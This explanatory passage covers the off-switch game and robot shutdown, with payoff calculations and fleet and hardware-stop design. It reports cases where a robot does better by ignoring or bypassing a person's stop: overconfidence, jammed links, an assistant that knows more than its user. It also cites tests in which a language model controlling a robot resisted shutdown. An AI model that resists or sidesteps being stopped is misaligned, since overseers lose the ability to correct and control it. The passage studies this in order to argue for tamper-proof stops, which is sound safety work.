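Safe interruptibility makes a robot indifferent to being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a positive reason to allow it. In the game, the robot's goal is to do what is good for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to veto it.

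Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0, because the person vetoes it | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse if the person always decides correctly, and that it is better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds messages to the game and finds that the person has no incentive to lie to the robot.

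The advantage of waiting shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from acting at once as long as e is below 0.4. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so acting at once is better if the person is wrong more than 1% of the time. In the paper's own model, people err mostly when little is at stake, so their mistakes matter less.

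Sometimes a robot should ignore a person's attempt to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that confidently overrides people is dangerous when it is wrong. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot that doubts more than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

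### When the person can't answer

The game assumes that the person can always respond. The following extension to unreliable links is only an illustration and isn't part of the paper. Suppose the person is unreachable with probability q, and a robot that gets no answer keeps waiting and achieves nothing. Waiting is then worth:

6(1 − q)

Waiting is worth more than 2 only while q is below two thirds. It is worth 3 when q = 0.5 but only 1.2 when q = 0.8, so a robot that chose the higher value would stop asking when jamming was heavy. A robot that was 99% sure of its action would stop asking once q passed about 1%, a level that an ordinary mobile network could easily exceed.

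The robot could instead ask and go ahead if nobody answers. If q is the chance that the person can't be reached, this is worth 6(1 − q) + 2q, which is better than acting at once unless the person is never reachable. But anyone who jams the link can then make the robot act without permission, so designers should not let the robot make this choice based on its own estimate of what is worthwhile. Under a heartbeat rule, the robot needs permission to continue, however confident it is.

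A perfect link doesn't solve the problem either if the robot and the person know different things. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a software assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or new version of an operating system, but only the person knows which version is running. The code is worth the following if it runs:

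| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | +3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the person's goals and trusts the person to be rational does better by sometimes bypassing the off switch.

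A remote operator watching compressed video from a robot is in a similar position, since the operator and the robot may each know something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. But giving the person somewhat more information, or letting the assistant send a few more messages, can make it defer less, so a better video feed won't necessarily make a robot defer more.

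These games show what a robot that maximises value would do. Many current robot models mainly copy recorded movements, so the games don't predict how those robots will behave. There is some direct evidence, though, from tests described in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, in which a language model controlling a robot sometimes resisted being shut down.

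### One central model or many identical copies

A company can run one model on a server for the whole fleet or install a copy of it on every robot. In either case, if training has given the model a tendency to avoid being stopped, every robot has that tendency.

Fleet training can spread a new tendency quickly. The system in *SOP* (2026) collects experience from many robots, trains one model in the cloud and typically sends new versions back within seconds to tens of seconds. A habit the model learned from a few robots could reach the whole fleet before anyone noticed. A correction could spread just as fast, but robots out of contact would keep the old version.

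The two arrangements differ more when someone needs to stop the model. Operators can shut down a central model at one server, but to stop an onboard model they have to stop every copy.

Identical copies of a model are easier to test because they all share the same problems. But a short test can easily miss a model that resists only one in 1,000 attempts to stop it, just as it can miss a rare fault in an update.

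### A stop that doesn't need the software's consent

Training a robot to accept stops is worthwhile, but it is a weak basis for safety. The proofs cover learners much simpler than a modern robot, and the incentive to defer can disappear when the robot is overconfident or the link is poor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside an AI agent's reasoning loop and that the agent can't tamper with. An emergency button that directly cuts the power fits this description and works the same way whatever the robot's software has learned.

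Cutting the power isn't enough to stop a car or drone safely, so each needs a separate program that brings it to a safe state. Neither training nor the model should be able to change that program.

Even an independent stop wouldn't have helped Adam, whose brakes worked all along. Bob's car needed a fixed minimum following distance, enforced by a program that its learning software couldn't override. A company can set such limits only for behaviour it has thought of, so it also needs to monitor how people use the stop. If stops become rarer, the robots may have improved, or people may have become afraid to press the button. The stop log looks the same in both cases, so the company has to ask drivers, passengers and warehouse workers whether they ever wanted to stop a robot but decided not to.
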